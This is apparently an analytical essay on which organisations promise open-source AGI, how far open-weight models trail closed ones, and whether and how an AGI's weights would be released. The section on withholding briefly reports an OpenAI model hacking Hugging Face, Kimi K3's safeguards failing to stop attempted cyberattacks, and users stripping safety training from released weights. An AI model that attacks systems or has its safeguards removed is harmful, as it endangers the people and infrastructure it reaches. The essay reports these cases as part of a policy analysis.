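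DeepSeek has a better record of releasing models than of defining its terms. According to ChinaTalk, it has released all its models since R1, in January 2025, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. In April 2026 it released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash. But it has not published its training data, so its models are open-weight, not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. An investor asked Liang how many outside teams could reproduce DeepSeek's models and results. In the published version of his answer, he discussed the supply of talent and the number of Chinese companies building models, but gave no figure.

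Liang told investors that open models and revenue are compatible, because businesses pay DeepSeek to run the models for them. In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures that implied daily income of $562,027 from R1 and V3, at a profit of 545% over costs. This was a theoretical maximum, since DeepSeek gave much of the service away or sold it at a discount, though ChinaTalk treats it as money earned. Liang said the company could commit fully to selling access to its models if technical progress stopped. According to The Low Down, he put up 40% of the first outside funding round himself, which should help him resist investors who would prefer that focus now.

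### Meta

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term vision was to build general intelligence, open-source it responsibly and make it widely available. He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition of general intelligence and that the important part was its breadth. He also said Meta would lean towards open source for as long as that was safe and made sense. That April he said on a podcast that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta made.

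Meta's models at the time, the Llama series, had downloadable weights, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the later versions. The Open Source Initiative does not accept such restrictions. By July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing about "personal superintelligence" and saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, predicted that people would be able to use superintelligence "beyond human capacity" within the next few years. He argues against letting a few institutions control it and wants every person to be able to direct it. His proposals include a free version for billions of people and an auction that sets the price of extra computing. Meta could provide all of that through a closed service. OpenAI made a similar case in 2024, when it defended itself against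 Musk by pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who used its free product.

Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that it has a "permissive" open-source licence and is light enough to run on a personal computer. For the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, Zuckerberg said only that Meta would give developers a way to access it, which could mean downloadable weights or a paid service. ARC Prize's results include a model called Muse Spark Open, a name that suggests at least one version of Spark has open weights. Glimmer is therefore the only one with a clearly reported open licence.

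### Smaller projects

Several smaller groups are more explicit than Meta about wanting general intelligence to be open, and some of them think language models are the wrong way to build it.

OpenCog Hyperon is an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI. It stores facts, goals and programs in one large network called the Atomspace. Programs in its language, MeTTa, are part of this network, so the system can inspect and rewrite its own code much as it updates a fact. Different methods work on the Atomspace, including a logic for uncertain statements, evolutionary search for new programs, and neural networks. When one method gets stuck, another is meant to help. Goertzel also founded SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services on a blockchain and hopes that a decentralised network will keep any single company from controlling an AGI.

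In early 2024, Goertzel said human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years. The main Hyperon paper, from 2023, mostly describes a design, with some early prototypes. Anyone can read Hyperon's code, but without scores on benchmarks also used for other systems, it is hard to tell how much closer it has come to general intelligence.

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, is trying to copy how the human neocortex learns. Hawkins believes the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns, each learning models of whole objects. In the project's software, Monty, a learning module receives input from a small sensor, like a fingertip moving over a mug. The module records what the sensor detects and where, and compares the sequence with its stored models. A curved surface could belong to a mug or a bowl, but a handle a few centimetres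 away rules out the bowl. Several modules can vote on what the object is, which makes recognition faster.

In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on a standard set of household objects in simulation. It recognised the objects and their orientation, and it could learn new ones without forgetting the old, using little computation. The result demonstrates continual learning, the problem Liang considers most important, but only on a very narrow task. The project publishes its code under the MIT licence and does its research in the open. Its stated aim is a general framework for AI that learns through movement and sensing, and it has not promised an AGI by any date.

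Reflection AI, an American company founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, has a more conventional plan to train large language models, improve them with reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success), and release them as an American answer to DeepSeek. It describes its ultimate goal as superintelligence. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, before releasing a frontier model, and was aiming to release its first in early 2026. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, told TechCrunch that the company would publish the weights but keep most of its data and training methods private, so even if it succeeded completely, the result would be open-weight rather than fully open-source.

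Prime Intellect, which says it wants to build open superintelligence, publishes more of its process. In November 2025 it released INTELLECT-3 along with the training software and practice tasks it had used, and reported that the model scored 88% on a 2025 mathematics competition for American high-school students. But the company built INTELLECT-3 on a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose training data is not public, so it cannot explain where most of the model's knowledge came from, even though its own stage of the work is completely open.

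Sentient, a project with roots in the cryptocurrency industry, says it is building open-source AGI. Its agent framework, ROMA, splits a question into smaller ones, hands them to other models or agents, and combines the answers. In September 2025 Sentient reported that a search system built this way scored about 46% on a set of questions designed to produce conflicting search results. Sentient has also proposed a format for models that people could download but use only with the owner's authorisation, so that the owner could charge for them. Requiring permission conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

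### The promises compared

| Organisation | What it means by AGI | What it promises to release | By when | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Broad access and benefits; some open-weight models, but no promise to release an AGI | No date | No agreed test |
| DeepSeek | No definition; continual learning is the missing piece | Weights of its most advanced models, "likely" | No date, and no critical point | No official test; perhaps a model that can build its successor |
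| Meta | Breadth (2024); superintelligence "beyond human capacity" (2026) | Access for everyone; some open models, chosen with care | "In the next few years" for superintelligence | No known test |
| OpenCog Hyperon and SingularityNET | Human-level general intelligence and beyond | Code and a decentralised network | Plausibly 2027–2032 | No known threshold |
| Thousand Brains Project | A general framework for learning through movement and sensing; not tied to a human level | Code and research | No date | Tests of object recognition so far |
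| Reflection AI | Superintelligence | Weights, but not most data or training methods | First model planned for early 2026; no date for superintelligence | No known test |
| Prime Intellect | Superintelligence | Weights, training software and practice tasks | No date | Ordinary benchmarks |
| Sentient | No precise threshold | Agent framework and models, some possibly with paid authorisation | No date | Ordinary benchmarks |

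## How far behind are open models, and when could an open AGI follow?

Most projects that promise an open AGI would release its weights and little else, so the best guide to their prospects is how well open-weight models have kept up with closed ones. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on a broad index of ability and further behind at some kinds of work. Models released with their training data, such as Olmo 3, trail by more.

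### Measuring the lag

The lag between open and closed models is the time since a closed model first matched the leading open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for 3 December using the Progress Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models across several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

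Lags at release are shorter than lags on an average day, which explains some of the disagreement between published figures. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead measured the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this generous rule, the average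 lag was four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. When Epoch AI required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months.

Two more estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and got a lag of about 4.4 months. The other estimate comes from *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Ian Reynolds, 2026), a survey published on 30 November by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It gives a range of two to five months, based on a composite ranking, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026).

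Open models may be further behind than these figures indicate. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI also thinks open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. A claim to have built an AGI should rest on performance on unfamiliar tasks, so the longer lag is probably more relevant.

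A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the closed models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in June. It was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The difference in score can change quickly. Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points below the closed leader on that index on 1 September. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points below the top closed models in early December. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, which may account for part of the change, but closed developers also released several stronger models that autumn.

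### Is the lag shrinking?

Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months, a new open-weight model prompts people to say that open models have never been closer to the frontier. They are judging the lag on the day it is shortest.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful case that open developers are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. For reasoning models, this took about 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. For models that work as agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

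The result rests on only three eras and depends on which benchmarks and models one picks. By Raschka's measure, the original R1 of January 2025 had already matched the frontier of 130 days earlier, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The halving also concerns only the first closed model of an era, and closed developers have usually released better ones by the time an open model matches it.

Projections of when the lag will disappear are weaker still. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using the Progress Index. Dborin himself had not believed the forecast. When he did the same for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or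 two, while the lag on most other measures had grown a little.

Mozilla's figures invite a similar projection. It reports that the time horizon doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed doubling, so closed models can do tasks $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, times as long. (Mozilla's published ratio is also 1.74, which confirms that 5.5 months is the closed figure.) If both trends continued, the gap would close after

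$$T = \frac{L \times D_o}{D_c - D_o},$$

where $L$ is the lag and $D_o$ and $D_c$ are the open and closed doubling times. This gives 4.4 × 3.9 / 1.6, or about 11 months, which from September 2026 means August 2027.

The denominator is a small difference between two uncertain estimates, so modest errors change the answer completely.

| Open doubling time | Closed doubling time | Time until the gap closes |
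|---|---|---|
| 3.9 months | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 4.5 months | 5.0 months | 40 months |
| 4.7 months | 4.7 months | Never |
| 5.5 months | 5.0 months | Never, and the gap widens |

The formula also implies that open models would pull ever further ahead of closed ones after August 2027, only because the lines cross. New data may not help much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. To estimate the time horizon of a model that can often do a day's work, testers need tasks that take people days or weeks, and such tasks are slow and expensive to produce.

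### Where open models are level, and where they trail

The table shows results that Mozilla and 凤凰网 report from the second half of 2026. Developers ran many of these tests on their own models.

| Kind of work | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages | Frontend Code Arena | Kimi K3, first at its debut | Below Kimi K3 |
| Working in a computer terminal | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 |
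| Software engineering | DeepSWE | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 69% | Best model: 74% |
| Harder software engineering | FrontierSWE | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Professional work | GDPval-AA v2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5, 92 Elo points higher |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | Multi-needle retrieval | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |
| Scientific computing | Terminal-Bench-Science | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |

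Elo points come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 92-point lead means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. That is a clear advantage in professional work, though Kimi K3 would still win more than a third of the comparisons. The difference in handling long documents is more worrying for anyone hoping for an open AGI. Models that cannot store new long-term memories depend on their context window to keep track of a long project, and a model that misses most of the window's contents will lose track of the project. The science result may be partly due to the choice of model, since DeepSeek uses the name Flash for its smaller models, but 凤凰网 also reports that most of the open models tested scored below 10%.

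Open models are also further behind in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the security lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

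For AGI, the average lag across such fields can be misleading. Suppose a closed model reaches five required abilities on the same day, and open models match them after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12 months. The average lag is 5.2 months. Under a definition that requires every ability, such as the one based on a well-educated adult, open AGI would arrive 12 months after closed AGI. If three of the five were enough, as on Google DeepMind's scale, it would arrive 4 months after.

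### Costs, computing and unreleased models

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects money to become the main obstacle. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he argues that the cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and that a company that gives away its best model loses much of what it could earn from it. He thinks Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai will all show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they continue. More companies would then release good small models, but fewer would release models near the frontier.

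Lambert proposes that companies that depend on open models pay for them jointly. If a training run cost $2 billion, ten members would pay $200 million each, and fifty would pay $40 million each. In return, members might influence the model's size or get early access. Lambert admits his instinct is that such a plan would fail, because training a model takes a focused team with its own vision, not a committee that tries to serve everyone. But he thinks economic pressure will eventually force companies to try it.

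So far, the number of companies releasing large open models has not obviously fallen. According to 凤凰网, Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection released notable open models this autumn, and Amazon has since joined them. But several of those models are small, and Amazon's was almost six months behind. Lambert expects the decline to take years, so a few months of frequent releases don't show that he is wrong.

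Leading closed developers also appear to use far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. It estimates about seven times as many for GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and about fifty times as many for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both of these estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, a company can stay within months of the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' computing power. Following is cheaper than leading because the leaders have already paid for the experiments that failed. A company that wanted to reach AGI first would have to pay for those experiments itself.

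The lags given so far start from the day a closed model was released to the public, not the day its developer first had it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Anthropic's Mythos finished training. If Fable 5.1 had a similar delay, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 93 days to about 207. Open developers also take time to release their models, so the correction should be the difference between the two delays. That correction would be largest for a closed developer that kept its strongest model for its own use, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with the internal models behind some of this autumn's mathematics.

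### How much do open models depend on closed ones?

A developer can catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while another, trained on examples generated with R1, solved 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

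Distilling a company's own model is uncontroversial, but in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission on an industrial scale. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a normal technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one of several reasons.

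The public evidence doesn't show which of them is right. R1 is a reason to doubt the official's view. It matched o1-preview within 130 days, even though DeepSeek couldn't simply copy o1's reasoning, which OpenAI hid from users. Kimi K3's first place in building web pages is also hard to explain by imitation alone, since a model that only imitates another seldom beats it. But final answers are useful training material even without the reasoning behind them. Private benchmarks also suggest that open models do worse on unfamiliar questions, which could result from learning largely by imitation, although training aimed at public tests would have the same effect.

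How long the lag lasts depends partly on how much open developers rely on distillation. If most of their progress comes from it, closed developers could lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious accounts or by withholding their best models, which would leave open developers only publicly available models to learn from. These measures would slow open developers much less if they rely mainly on published research, hired staff and their own experiments. Cloutier and colleagues expect other labs to work out each advance eventually, and to do so faster with distillation.

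### Open AGI first, or open AGI later

"Open-source AGI" could mean that the first AGI is open, or that an open one exists some months after a closed one. The measurements support only the second meaning. No index described here shows an open-weight model ahead of all closed ones overall, and most of what helps open developers, including distillation and other people's published results, helps them reproduce advances that others have already made.

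An open developer could still reach AGI first if it found something the closed companies lacked. Continual learning, which DeepSeek is working on, is a plausible candidate because the leading closed models lack it too. A closed company could also publish its best model. Past lags are almost no help in estimating how likely either is.

If an open AGI follows a closed one, the same lag in months could matter more than it does now. Suppose AI research done by AI halved the closed models' doubling time from 5.5 months to 2.75. With a lag of 4.4 months, or 1.6 doublings, closed models would handle tasks about three times as long as open ones could, instead of 1.74 times. The open model would still meet any fixed threshold 4.4 months after the closed one, but it would be much weaker than the closed models available by then.

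### When might AGI itself arrive?

The date of an open AGI is the date of a closed one plus the lag, and the closed date is far less certain than the lag. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, reports median forecasts of 2047 for AI that can do every task and 2116 for AI that can do every occupation.

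Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the 69-year gap between the two dates. The second question came after questions about particular occupations, which may have made respondents think of jobs that are hard to automate. Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the first reasoning models. They were also unstable, as the same questions had produced dates of 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

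A newer panel considered a milestone closer to METR's definition of AGI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047, both assuming it happens this century. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs, and its members might give earlier dates today. But because the milestone requires every such occupation, a single one in which AI lags could delay it for years.

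| Question | Range of answers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind are open-weight models? | About 2 to 10 months | 8 months |
| When will AI beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation? | 2047 (superforecasters) to 2050 (experts) | 3 years |
| When will machines be able to do all human work? | 2047 (tasks) to 2116 (occupations) | 69 years |

The two wordings of the 2023 survey produced forecasts that differ about a hundred times as much as the estimates of the lag do. Even the small disagreement between experts and superforecasters is more than four times as wide as the spread in lag estimates, and it compares only medians, leaving out how unsure each person was. A precise definition of AGI would therefore help more to predict when an open AGI will exist than a better measurement of the lag would. The exception is if companies stop releasing open models near the frontier,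 because the lag would then grow by a month every month, which an average of past lags doesn't account for.

Once the threshold for AGI is fixed, the lag can be used to estimate when an open version would follow. Google DeepMind's researchers rated Llama 2 an "Emerging" AGI in 2023, so by that low standard an open-weight AGI has existed for three years. If testers agreed that Astra, released in September 2026, meets the next level, "Competent", a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. By the forecasting panel's standard, both closed and open AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2031, whether the lag was two months or ten.

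## Would a developer who believed it had built AGI still release it?

Any estimate of when an open AGI might follow a closed one assumes that somebody will publish the weights. Developers have released models at the level Google DeepMind calls "Emerging" without much hesitation. The decision would be harder for a system that matched skilled professionals at most mental work, which is what AGI means here. A company would have much more to gain by keeping such a system to itself, and releasing it would be far more useful to criminals and hostile states.

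OpenAI and Meta both became more guarded as their models improved. A developer that sets out to build open-source AGI, then releases every model except the AGI, has dropped its stated goal. It wanted an AGI, and openness was useful along the way. A developer can avoid this by saying in advance what would make it withhold the model. People could check whether it kept a promise to release an AGI unless independent testers found a particular danger. A promise to release it "if it is safe" commits the developer to very little if the developer is the only judge.

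### The case for withholding

A company that runs a closed model can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies other people hold. Supporters of open models accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed the letter.

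Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that users can often remove the safeguards easily. Some safeguards are weak to begin with. A joint US and UK government assessment, quoted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The assessment also rated the offensive abilities of the best Chinese models well below those of the best American ones. But AISI puts the lag in this field at four to seven months, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could soon appear in an open one with weaker safeguards.

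It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for what an open model does. When an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face knew whom to approach. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) reports that Hugging Face proposed a $100 million settlement. If the attack had come from a modified open model, the original developer could have replied that somebody else had made it dangerous, and Hugging Face might never have found out who had modified it.

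Because nobody can undo a release, a developer may have reason to wait even if it thinks releasing the model would probably do good. Suppose it sees a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 units and a 10% chance of harm worth 50. Releasing now has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If three months of testing would show which outcome to expect, and the delay reduced the benefit to 9, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the developer would withhold the model in the bad case. If the tests showed nothing, the delay would reduce the expected value of release to 3.1. But a developer that reasons this way may never release anything, because it can always think of another test.

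### The case for release

The reasons for release also get stronger as models improve. If one company rented out the only system that could do most professional work, it could set the price, choose its customers and see much of what they were working on. A government with power over that company could do the same. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the US government has already imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails. A foreign hospital or ministry with the weights of an equally good model would not have had to wait for that agreement.

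The Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, called in September 2026 for the US to develop more open models. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorses the call, arguing that open models promote competition through local control and lower costs. Those are good reasons to release ordinary models and would apply to an AGI too, but they don't address the worry about misuse.

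Microsoft's letter does try to answer it. The signatories argue that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company's staff. The Hugging Face incident supports the first claim, since the model involved was OpenAI's. The second depends on what the developer releases. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers without the training data and later training methods can't verify a developer's safety claims or fully understand a model's behaviour. A release that met the Open Source AI Definition would allow much better scrutiny than weights alone. A company could also let outside auditors examine a closed model, but Tan and colleagues note that the company can revoke their access, and that auditors often can't confirm which version they are testing.

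The signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This argument became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found old vulnerabilities in important software and gave access only to selected partners. Some people concluded that an open model of that strength would be a disaster. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert replied that the world can't rely on one private company to decide how secure its essential infrastructure is. Organisations outside the programme might use an open model to harden their own systems. He also recalled that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had not come true.

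Lambert relied on two further protections, cost and delay. He guessed that running a model of Mythos's size would take about 100 high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day. That would exclude most teenagers, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group, and it would exclude fewer people each year. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for GPT-4's ability fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. On that trend, $10,000 a day would fall to less than $400 in three years. But part of the fall came from newer, smaller models, so the cost of running the original model would drop more slowly.

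The delay before open models catch up matters more. Lambert called it a blessing that open developers took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, because defenders could use that time to prepare. AISI's later estimate of the delay for cybersecurity was shorter. The argument still applies to an open AGI that follows a closed one, but not to one that comes first, because nobody would have had time to prepare. Lambert accepted that cyberattacks might turn out to be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights becomes morally grey.

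Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecasting project, takes the argument from delay much further. In a 2025 forum debate about why such forecasts leave out open models, he suggested that a minor lab might release a model about a year behind the frontier, though he thought the obvious risks might deter the lab. By then, he argued, much stronger closed systems would probably detect and contain anyone who misused it. His critic asked how a model could be terrifying one year and harmless the next. That could happen if governments and companies had used the stronger systems for defence, but the safety of open models would then depend on a few powerful closed ones, which many supporters of openness want to avoid.

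### Attackers and defenders

Most of this disagreement is about who would gain more from a very capable model. Smith, Patel and colleagues recommend judging the marginal risk in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), meaning the risk that openness adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. The marginal risk may be small for a model that only matches what anyone can rent. It would be larger if companies offered the closed equivalent only to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

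In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of Microsoft's letter and said he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears that an attack could take far less time to prepare than a defence. That is a good reason not to generalise from software, where a developer can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days. An AGI would be good at both biology and software, and if its weights were published, attackers could use them as well as defenders.

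A developer could try to leave out the most dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering the training data. The resulting system might still match a well-educated adult, since few such adults know much about dangerous pathogens. It couldn't replace experts in every field, so it might not be an AGI by METR's definition. Filtering would protect people less if the system learned as efficiently as a gifted person, because it could learn the missing material from whatever its user supplied.

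Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial interest. Artzi observes that open models threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations, while Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models on its chips. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei publicly argues that the government should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testers would then be able to examine part of the argument about attackers and defenders, but testing a model can't show how quickly the rest of the world will repair its software.

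### What governments did in 2026

The US government debated restricting open models in 2026, but intervened more in the release of closed ones. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. It encourages developers to give the government access to models before release, but says it is not intended to create a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, says the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The administration had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

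Kimi K3 then brought open models into the debate. The ChinaTechNews article *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. But the testing framework that the White House showed to companies on 4 August left out American open-weight models and, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) says the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so these details come from people who had heard about it privately.

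By mid-October the US had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals in Congress that would keep Chinese models out of the federal government or the Defense Department. Neither was law, and neither would stop a private company from downloading a Chinese model.

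The August exemption might not last until an open AGI exists. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, and Xinhua's sources said that a breakthrough in ability could bring an open model under review. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that a mandatory rule could face a constitutional challenge because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. An American ban would also do little to stop people from downloading weights elsewhere. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) argues that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, and that no such agreement is close.

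China supports open models without promising to let companies release everything. In Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said countries should "encourage open source and openness" and "ensure security and controllability". Webster reads the speech as an unresolved balance between the two goals. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the legal scholar Chen Bing has proposed sorting technology into three tiers. Developers would register basic technology with the government, submit frontier technology to security reviews and export controls, and in principle keep the technology most important to national security closed. An AGI would almost certainly belong in the last tier.

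Chen's proposal is not law, but the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Chinese lab leaders nevertheless reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Webster suggests that officials can wait because American developers are ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first. If so, Chinese officials tolerate open models partly because the country's companies are behind, and DeepSeek might lose permission to publish its model if it reached AGI first.

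The European Union's AI Act already treats the most capable open models differently from other open models. Article 53 exempts developers from some technical documentation requirements if they publish a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, whether or not the weights are public.

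The Act presumes that a model has systemic-risk capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, 3% below that threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, so an efficient AGI could still be covered. The Act doesn't forbid publishing an AGI's weights, but the developer would lose the exemption and would have to reduce the risks before release, since it couldn't change other people's copies afterwards.

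### Delayed, vetted and public release

A developer has several other options if it isn't willing to publish an AGI's weights immediately. The last column of the table applies the Open Source AI Definition, which also requires code and a full account of the data.

| Course | What it offers | Main weakness | Open under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Time for testing and repairs | The developer may keep extending the delay | Not at first; yes once the developer publishes everything required |
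| Release to vetted users | Early access for defenders | Somebody decides who is trustworthy | No |
| Public ownership | Control by an accountable institution | Governments may also want secrecy | Only if the institution publishes everything required on open terms |

Delay is the only one of these options that leads to an open AGI by itself. The Open Source AI Definition sets no deadline, so a system can qualify years after its developer built it. A model held back for a year would be well behind the newest closed models, but it would still be an AGI by any fixed standard. Whether a year is long enough depends on the danger. Companies could fix a lot of software in that time, but might not be able to prepare for a new disease. A developer could make a promise to release later harder to break by naming the date in advance and giving a copy of the weights to an independent trustee.

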